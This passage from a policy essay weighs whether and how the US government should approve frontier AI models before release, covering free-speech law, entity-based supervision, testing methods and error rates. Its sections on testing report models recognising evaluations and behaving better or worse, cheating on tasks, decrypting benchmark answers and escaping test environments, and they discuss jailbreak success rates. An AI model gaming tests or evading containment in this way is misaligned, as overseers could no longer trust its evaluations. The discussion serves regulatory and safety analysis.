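Congress can deal with much of this by exempting small developers. The June draft of the Great American AI Act applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and a law could set its threshold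 to cover about five of them. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, a $10 million review would add one percent to that spending.

Large companies do not always welcome such rules, and may see a review they would have to pay for as a burden even if it keeps out rivals. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told the Examiner that the draft's audits could put trade secrets at risk.

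Size thresholds are less helpful for open-weight models. A reviewer might approve a hosted model because its developer promises to police misuse. A developer that publishes weights would instead have to show that the model was safe no matter who used it, even with its safeguards removed. An exemption would spare small developers this test but leave their models unreviewed. A large developer would still face the test, and might stop publishing the weights of its best models.

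Supporters of a veto can reply that the test is harder for open-weight models because their release is irreversible. That is a good reason for the difference, but researchers and small businesses would still lose free alternatives to the hosted models of a few large companies. Congress therefore has to choose between more competition and a better chance of stopping a dangerous open-weight release. For hosted models, the argument about market power affects only where Congress sets the threshold.

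### Code, speech and prior restraint

Thierer and Chilson think drug-style approval of a tool that generates text looks a lot like a prior restraint, which is a government rule or order that stops people from expressing something before they have expressed it. The Cato Institute goes further, saying that AI tools "are speech". American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after the fact, because the public never sees what was held back, and they presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional.

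The closest precedent is the fight over encryption in the 1990s. The government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. He needed a license to put the code online because foreigners could see it there. He sued, arguing that programmers use code to communicate ideas.

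A federal district court agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999. The panel found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked the protections the Supreme Court required in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

Ronald Freedman had shown a film at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction. It said a state could require people to submit films in advance only if the procedure protected them in several ways:

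- The censor has to prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it.
- Any ban before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide promptly.

If these protections applied in full to AI models, they would rule out an approval system like the FDA's. An AI agency would have to decide within a short deadline and then justify any refusal to a judge. The result would look more like the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act than like drug approval.

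The counter-argument is that a model is a functional product. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) say the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write in readable code and discuss with each other, but probably doesn't protect the weights, which are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads to learn what the developer thinks. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, which the Ninth Circuit's ruling did not protect. Mark and Scher favor approval and work for organizations concerned about dangerous AI, but other cases support their distinction. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected but that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the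 Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, even though the program was partly speech.

Opponents can respond that model weights, unlike most machinery, produce language that readers have a right to receive. Mark and Scher accept part of this argument and expect courts to protect what a person writes with a model's help, as they protect what a person writes with any other tool. That would make it risky for an agency to refuse a model because officials disliked its opinions. Refusing a model because it can break into power stations would be much easier to defend. A refusal over biological weapons would fall somewhere in between, because the danger comes from information the model gives its user.

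The law is unsettled. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its export rules, so the ruling binds no one. The Supreme Court has relaxed the *Freedman* requirements for permit systems that do not depend on what people say, such as Chicago's system for large gatherings in parks, which it upheld in 2002. Mark and Scher think approval would probably survive even if the First Amendment applied. They consider administrative law a greater obstacle, because Congress would have to grant the power clearly and ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

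Free speech is the only one of these objections that a court could use to strike down an approval law outright. A court probably wouldn't do so if the law named a few physical dangers, set a short deadline and let companies appeal quickly to a judge. The outcome is least certain for open-weight models, because their developers have the best claim to be publishing something, but the safety case for prior approval is also strongest for these models.

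### Supervising the company instead of the model

Some opponents of approval now want Congress to pass a law anyway, because they think the improvised system of 2026 is worse. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), a Cato article published after Fable 5 returned, says that even a flawed FDA-style law would require officials to give public reasons and allow appeals, neither of which the White House did. Londoño expects any veto to invite political favoritism, but thinks a secret and informal one invites more. In November, his article *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) argued that the threat of a presidential veto gave Congress a reason to choose a lighter law.

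Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan offer the most developed design for a law without model-by-model approval, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House science office in 2025. They propose "entity-based regulation", in which the law would apply to the few large companies that build frontier models and cover everything risky those companies do.

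Opponents of government approval began with the practical problem that the amount of computing used to train a model had become a poor guide to what it could do. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Soon after the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which did better than earlier models at mathematics and coding largely because it spent more time reasoning before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models in those subjects, though it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

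The amount of computing used to train a model is also hard to define. A company may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a training run that failed halfway, and a law would have to specify whether the extra computing counts. It would also have to specify how to treat a small model built on a design found using a much larger one. Each of these rules would give companies a new way to stay just below the threshold.

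Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI company is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. A pill does not usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its management fails, so regulators supervise banks continuously. An AI company keeps changing its models, and it may be careless with a valuable algorithm, hire a saboteur or combine two fairly safe models into a dangerous system. A review of one model before release would miss all of these risks.

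Under their proposal, regulators would supervise any company above the $1 billion threshold. The company might have to report regularly on any dangerous new abilities it had found and how it had tested for them. It might also have to report any major decision likely to increase a model's abilities or risks, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product. Regulators would therefore not have to define what counts as a new model, which Carpenter and Ezell consider one of the hardest parts of approval.

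A company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. With so few firms at the frontier, this would also be easy to spot.

Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the supervisor could do about a danger. Their framework could require no more than public reports, or it could involve licenses and constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants. It therefore establishes which companies the law covers but not whether the government may block a release. Bank regulators, the model for the idea, can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. An AI supervisor with the same power could halt a release, much as an emergency order would.

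A version that required only reports would leave the release decision to the developer. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a company's safety practices to be good enough, and says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Another possibility is a self-regulatory organization like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, and a company could appeal its decisions first to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

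Entity-based regulation would do little about dangerous models from companies below the spending threshold. As training gets cheaper, more of these companies could build a model that helps with biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They recommend heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models, because strict limits on who may possess dangerous models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement.

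## Whether a model's safety can be shown before release

A regulator who supervised whole companies would still have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, as an approval agency must for each model. US law sets no standard for this. Commerce named none when it forced Fable 5 offline in June, and members of Congress wrote to ask what its criteria were. Drug law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled investigations, and AI developers would need some comparable standard.

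Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug trials work as evidence because reviewers already know most of the ways a medicine can hurt people, and because these harms are common enough to count in a large trial. Many drugs put a heavy load on the liver, for example, and researchers have well-tested ways to measure the damage and estimate how likely it is. Frontier AI meets neither condition, and Carpenter and Ezell think this may be the greatest obstacle to approving it as the FDA approves drugs.

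An accident that happens once in ten years of worldwide use will almost never happen during a test. Testers therefore measure something they expect to correlate with the danger, such as whether a model can break into a practice network. Medical researchers call this kind of measure a surrogate endpoint. They use tumor size as a surrogate for survival, for example, and can later check it against how long patients lived. AI testers have had few disasters to check their surrogates against, so they don't know how well the surrogates work.

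A developer could try to show that its model is too weak to do serious harm, that safeguards keep people from using the model's dangerous abilities, or that the developer has dealt with every risk on an agreed list.

| Evidence | What the developer submits | What counts as failure | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | Results of dangerous tasks that the model attempted with its safeguards off | A score above the limit | That testers saw the model's best work, and that it will not improve later |
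| Strong safeguards | Results of attacks on the model as customers would use it | An attack that gets seriously dangerous help | That nobody will find a new attack |
| Safety case | A written argument, with experiments behind each claim | A requirement that the evidence does not meet | That the list of requirements is complete |

### A model too weak to do harm

A capability limit is attractive because officials need not trust the developer's filters. If a model cannot plan an attack, it does not matter who gets hold of it. Testers turn off the safeguards first, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the spring of 2026, and developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none.

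CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, used this method to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. Kimi K3 made ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

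A legal limit on capability has to specify whether it applies to a model's average or best attempt. Kimi K3 might well pass a limit based on average performance, but it completed the whole attack in one of the ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. If each independent attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

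Ten attempts also measure a success rate very roughly. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 44 percent. If it fails all ten, the rate could still be as high as 26 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success. A frontier developer could afford that. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used $50 of computing in its quickest successful run on a harder simulated network.

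Choosing which test to require is difficult because two tests can point to opposite decisions about the same model. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy, a test network with no deliberately planted way in, and that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did worse on a test that uses real software and hardware, run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI for security risks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the top-level "Elite" ones. A rule based on the Elite challenges would have allowed GPT-6 Astra's release, while a rule based on Zero Energy would have blocked it. Neither test settles what the model could do to a real company. Zero Energy had no security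 staff defending it, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 points out.

Small differences between test results can also decide whether a model passes. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored 21.4 percent on the Chrome test. The joint report on Kimi K3, published 15 days later, puts GLM-5.2's score at 24 percent. If the legal limit had been 23 percent, GLM-5.2 would have passed under one report and failed under the other.

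The larger problem is that frontier models are no longer weak in the areas that worry officials. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now do better than PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. In 2025 they began to complete hacking tasks that usually require ten years of experience. By July 2026, Kimi K3 and four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones. A capability limit would still be an easy way to clear smaller models, but many of the models an approval law is meant for would fail it.

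### Safeguards that withstand attack

A developer whose model fails the capability test can argue that customers will never reach the dangerous abilities. It would submit the product as it plans to sell it, including the model's trained refusals, the classifiers that screen conversations and the account monitoring. Outside testers would then try to get forbidden help from it. The law would have to define a serious breach, since Commerce and Anthropic disagreed in June over what counts as one.

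Developers already publish some relevant numbers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement, but a regulator can't tell from it how often a determined attacker would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 59 percent of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because a technique that fails once will often fail again and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It could also be higher for an attacker who invents a technique that the tests did not include. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes repeating old jailbreaks on the new model and running new automated attacks. Repeating old jailbreaks catches weaknesses that return, but the new attacks are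 limited to what the attacking software can generate.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how much a safety result depends on what testers ask the model to do. Testers first gave it 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. They then gave it ten tasks that required developing working attacks on software over as many as 300 turns, and it never refused. A regulator who saw only the first result would have thought the safeguards were fairly good.

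CAISI also asked the model sensitive biological questions. It measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so officials cannot tell from the results whether a beginner could have used the answers. A test closer to a drug trial would have a control group. Researchers could give the model to one group of beginners and ordinary search tools to a similar group, then compare how far each got with a harmless laboratory task about as difficult as a dangerous one. This would be slower than an automated test, and the harmless task would still be a stand-in for the dangerous one, but the comparison would show how much the model helped beyond ordinary search tools.

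CAISI treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse, because anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can remove the refusals. A regulator could therefore approve such a model only if it judged that the model's capabilities were low or that defenses outside the model were good enough. Several hosted models got out of their test environments in 2026, so their developers would need separate evidence that containment and monitoring work.

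### A full safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine different kinds of evidence. For example, a developer might show that its model is too weak to help with a chemical weapon, but concede that it is good at hacking and rely on safeguards against that risk. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together support the conclusion.

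*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier AI, adapts the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. The process has four steps:

1. Before training starts, the developer asks for a training authorization. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will grow, and lets the regulator verify its safety and security measures.
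2. During training, the regulator writes a certification basis, which lists every requirement for legal release. The developer plans a set of experiments to meet each one.
3. After training, the parties carry out the experiments, verify them and check the results against the requirements.
4. If the model meets them all, the regulator issues a deployment card that specifies how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue.

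Suppose one requirement is that the model must not enable someone without scientific training to make a listed pathogen. The developer might submit a trial with beginners, a report from biologists who tried to defeat the safeguards, and evidence that the weights would be hard to steal. If the trial showed that the model without safeguards helped beginners a great deal, the argument for safety would depend on the safeguards and the security of the weights. The reviewer would then know which claims to scrutinize most, which a list of test scores would not show.

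The estimates in the first step could also be useful evidence. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints during training to find out how predictable and manageable progress is. A developer that expected its model to solve 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks and then measured 60 percent does not understand the model well, even if 60 percent is below the limit. A bad result is harder for a developer to explain away if it filed its prediction in advance.

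The weakness of a safety case is its list of requirements. *Certified Safe* describes writing a complete list and designing a reliable experiment for each item as major challenges. Aviation engineers learned much of what belongs on their list from crashes. Carpenter and Ezell cite a warning from finance, where officials' stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. People who attack AI models in tests likewise tend to test for dangers they have already imagined.

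Khan found that loss of control still has no agreed measure. If the regulator kept it on the list, no frontier model could pass, but leaving it off would make the safety case look complete while omitting one of the gravest risks. The regulator could compromise by accepting indirect evidence for now, such as many observations of how a model behaves at work. As part of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The value of this evidence depends on whether the model behaves in a simulation as it would in real work.

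### Models that recognize a test

A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which may make it look better or worse than it is. A pill, by contrast, has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy.

A model that recognizes a test can get an inflated score for ability, which could lead a regulator to overestimate its danger. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where Opus 4.6, during a test of how well models find obscure facts online, worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The regulator could instead underestimate the danger if a model behaved well only because it knew it was being tested.

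There is early evidence that a model can behave better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice spent just a couple of days on this and calls it tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. But the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the experiment.

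Anthropic's own investigation reached a similar conclusion. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, it judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offered little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A regulator would need that estimate to know whether to trust the audit more or less. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that awareness of tests in Chinese models rose within months from near zero to almost the US level.

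Safety tests can also understate how safely a model behaves. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real work. In the tests, an agent working on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. Telling a model about the test without explaining its purpose made no significant difference. Explaining the purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect explanations moved them in opposite directions.

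A regulator therefore cannot correct every score by the same amount. It would need each developer to compare test results with real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. The problem is worse for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of what it can do. If a model breaks into a practice network without cheating, it has the skill, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks the skill, because the model might have performed below its ability.

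### Abilities that appear after approval

A test measures the model together with its instructions, its tools and the time it has to work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt its maker recommended. Users will try far more prompts and tools than testers can, and some will find better ones. The title of a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which Carpenter and Ezell cite, states that AI capabilities can improve significantly "without expensive retraining".

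Developers also keep training models after announcing them. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain that difference. But the later version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. A regulator who had approved the early version because it failed that test would have had to reconsider the approval.

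The regulator could leave a margin by setting the legal limit well below the level it considered dangerous. It could also let approvals expire, or require a new test when a developer added tools or trained the model further. These measures would work for hosted models. For an open-weight model, the margin would have to cover everything other people might do with the model for as long as copies existed, and nobody can estimate that with much confidence.

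### How often a test has to be right

No test is perfect, so the practical question is how many errors an approval system can tolerate. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 2 percent of frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones.

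Of the 116 models that fail, only 18 are dangerous, or about 15.5 percent. Most failures are false alarms because harmless models are so much more common. Of the 884 models that pass, two are dangerous, or about 0.23 percent.

Whether officials should block a model that is probably harmless depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous once the result is known. Let *H* be the expected net harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *B* the benefit that society loses when officials block a harmless one. Release costs *pH* on average, while blocking costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is the better choice when

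*H* / *B* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

For a failed model in the example, the right-hand side is 98 divided by 18, or about 5.4, so officials should block the model if releasing a dangerous one would do more than 5.4 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. For a model that passed, the figure is 882 divided by 2, or 441. The test result should therefore change the decision only if the ratio of harms is between 5.4 and 441. Below that range, officials should release even the models that fail, and above it, they should block even the models that pass.

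The table repeats the calculation with different assumptions. In the last row, the test catches only 45 percent of dangerous models, which could happen if half of the models it would otherwise catch recognized the test and behaved well.

| Assumption | Chance that a failed model is dangerous | Block a failed model if *H*/*B* is above | Block even a passed model if *H*/*B* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
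| 0.2% of models are dangerous | 1.8% | 55 | 4,491 |
| 2% are dangerous | 15.5% | 5.4 | 441 |
| 20% are dangerous | 69% | 0.44 | 36 |
| 2% are dangerous, but the test catches only 45% of them | 8.4% | 11 | 80 |

In the earlier example, a model is worth $5 billion and a disaster would cost $2 trillion. If a dangerous model is certain to cause the disaster, the ratio is 400. Officials should then block a model that fails the test under every assumption in the table, so people who disagree widely about how common dangerous models are could still agree on that, though they would disagree about models that pass. With the original numbers, releasing a model that passes is only slightly better than blocking it, but if the test catches only 45 percent of dangerous models, officials should block it. For catastrophic risks, how well an approval system works therefore depends most on how many dangerous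 models get through, while critics of approval usually stress false alarms.

A second test can reduce the false alarms. If the 116 failed models took another test with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 26 would fail again, and some 62 percent of those would be dangerous. The gain would be much smaller if both tests tended to make the same mistakes, as two hacking tests without human defenders might. Delaying a release for a retest also does less harm than refusing it permanently, so a brief delay can be worthwhile even when a permanent ban is not.

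### What the FDA's error rates suggest

Economists have applied similar reasoning to drugs. Statisticians conventionally design a trial so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated the error rate that would minimize expected harm to patients. That rate was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the conventional figure, but between 1.2 and 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, where the conventional standard was slightly too lax.

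An earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), shows how such numbers are calculated. They assumed that a drug entering the trial had a 50 percent chance of working. They scored the severity of each disease by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07 by the same method. Rejecting a good drug was thus about ten times as harmful per patient as approving a useless one for pancreatic cancer, but less harmful for prostate cancer.

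Their model also counted harm during the trial, including the delay for everyone waiting for a drug that worked. The best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug had 1,027 patients in each group, compared with 2,414 for a prostate cancer drug.

The same argument counts against a single pass mark for AI. An agency could accept more mistaken approvals for a model whose worst likely use was fraud than for one that might help make a pathogen. A terrible potential disaster is a reason to hold back a doubtful model, since the people it would hurt may gain nothing from the release. With drugs, severity has the opposite effect, because patients with a terrible disease may die without a doubtful drug, which is a reason to approve it.

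The drug calculation is also based on data. Montazerhodjat and Lo took their costs from national health statistics. Their assumption that half of drugs work was cruder, but researchers can replace it with results from earlier trials. Draft FDA guidance on such methods describes the starting probability as information from before the study rather than a personal belief, according to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026). An AI regulator would have no comparable data to support a figure like the 2 percent in the example, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions based on estimated risk for this reason.

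### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence would be tests whose results predict what happens after release. Before each launch, testers could file their scores with a public body, along with a forecast of how often people would misuse the model in particular ways or how often it would exceed its instructions. A year later, someone else would compare the forecasts with the incidents. Catastrophes are too rare to test forecasts this way, but a hosted model handles so many requests that even a misstep that happens once in a million tasks would produce enough cases to compare. Researchers would then have to check whether models that cause more small incidents also come closer to causing large ones.

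The comparison would need common definitions and honest reports, which the FRONTIER Act's incident rules might eventually provide. It would also have to allow for differences in safeguards and customers. If a company puts its strongest safeguards on its most capable model, that model may score high and still cause few incidents because the safeguards worked.

Officials could measure a test's error rates sooner by planting known cases. One team would secretly train some copies of a model to have a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, such as skill in attacking an invented computer system, and a second team would try to pick those copies out from ordinary ones. If the second team found 18 of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 90 percent, although the true rate could be from about 68 to 99 percent. The share of ordinary copies it wrongly flagged would give the false alarm rate.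 The first team could also train some of the planted copies to hide the ability when they recognized a test.

If the tests proved accurate, the argument that approval rests on guesswork would be weaker, and legislators could use the measured error rates to set the pass mark. If scores did not predict later incidents, refusing models on that basis would impose costs without reducing risk. Incident records would largely omit open-weight models, so officials would have to judge tests of those models by planted cases and whatever victims and investigators reported.

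## Who would judge, and who would check the judge

Even an accurate safety test may not affect a decision if the people in charge can ignore it. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's newest models a few days before the Commerce Department forced them offline in June 2026, and its head reportedly received a briefing on their capabilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that this work had little influence. The decision came instead from a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

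A law could give one body's findings legal weight. Congress would have to choose who tests a model, who decides whether it can be released to the public, and who hears the company's appeal. It could give these jobs to different bodies.

### The candidates

Members of Congress disagree about which department should be in charge. Hashim and colleagues note that the three main bills of December 2026 would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gave the job to the Energy Department. The kill switch bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet department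 for AI.

| Candidate | Expertise | Access to secrets | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI or a new Commerce office | Strong at testing models, but short of staff | Sees unreleased models; needs other agencies' help on weapons | The White House can replace its leaders | Fast for familiar tests |
| Energy Department laboratories | Nuclear and biological weapons, large computers | Very good | Their department also works with AI companies | Slower until they build a testing program |
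| National Security Agency | Hacking | Very good | Part of the Pentagon | Fast on hacking |
| Licensed private auditors | Can pay market salaries | Good inside the company, poor on classified threats | Developers choose and pay them | Fast once they know the company |
| Federal courts | None of their own | Judges can read classified papers in private | Judges have life tenure | Days for a temporary order, months for a full ruling |

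Commerce employs the testers, but its main mission is economic growth, which could conflict with safety. NIST, the standards institute that houses the center, lists among its duties guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring US "dominance" of international standards. Officials with those duties might find it awkward to announce that a leading American model is dangerous. The FAA had a similar conflict until 1996, because it was legally required both to promote air travel and to police its safety. Congress then removed the duty to promote air travel.

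Senator Cantwell wants scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models can help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The laboratories could fill a gap in CAISI's work, since CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's biological answers were correct. Checking them requires people who know the right answers and may lawfully discuss them. However, the Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories, has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be judging its own partners.

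The June executive order already lets the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered". The agency knows more about hacking than any other candidate, but it is not the obvious choice to judge a model that explains how to grow a pathogen. It is also part of the Pentagon, which is fighting Anthropic in court. Even if its staff judged Anthropic's models fairly, few outsiders could confirm it.

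Senator Cruz has said he would prefer independent judges to make the decision. Rozen reports that Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those blocks in federal court, but had not settled how much power the government would have. They also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). In late September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

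Those plans leave open whether officials would need a court order to stop a release. If they did, the developer could release the model while the judge was still considering the case. If the developer instead had to sue to lift a block, the model would stay off the market during the case. Either way, the judge would depend on witnesses from the developer and the government's testers, so courts are better placed to review a decision than to make the first one.

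### What CAISI can afford

CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026. Congress supplied $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, Transformer reports. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. The FDA, which oversees far more products, had about 18,000 employees and received about $6.7 billion in fiscal year 2023, after a request for more than $8 billion.

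Pay is another limit. The ordinary federal scale in Washington reached a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, and IFP estimates that each technical employee at that salary costs about $350,000 including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. Special hiring rules let the center exceed the cap for some senior scientists. The FDA has a broader exception under a 2016 law, which lets it pay scientists up to the president's salary of $400,000.

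IFP estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in the administration's AI plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. Those tasks do not include approving models. Britain's spending would be $850 million if scaled in proportion to the US federal budget.

The White House also acknowledges the shortage. Its science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But a House spending rule limits the bill to $20 million, less than the White House requested.

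More money would not fix the turnover in the center's leadership. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director in April. By some accounts, this was partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Paul Christiano, who led the center's safety work and had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI, has also left. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give most of the new regulatory work to a new under secretary. The commerce secretary could appoint this official without the Senate vote that the department's other under secretaries need.

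Some evidence suggests that the British institute gets more done. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their summer models list several vulnerabilities that British testers found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found flaws that the companies did not list. A regulator with 43 people could not examine every frontier model closely and would have to rely on someone else's work, as the FAA relied on Boeing's.

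### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The FAA let Boeing choose employees to check parts of its aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid and managed them. They worked in a unit of about 1,500 people, supervised by an FAA office of roughly 45. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had handed the unit 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

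The new aircraft had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

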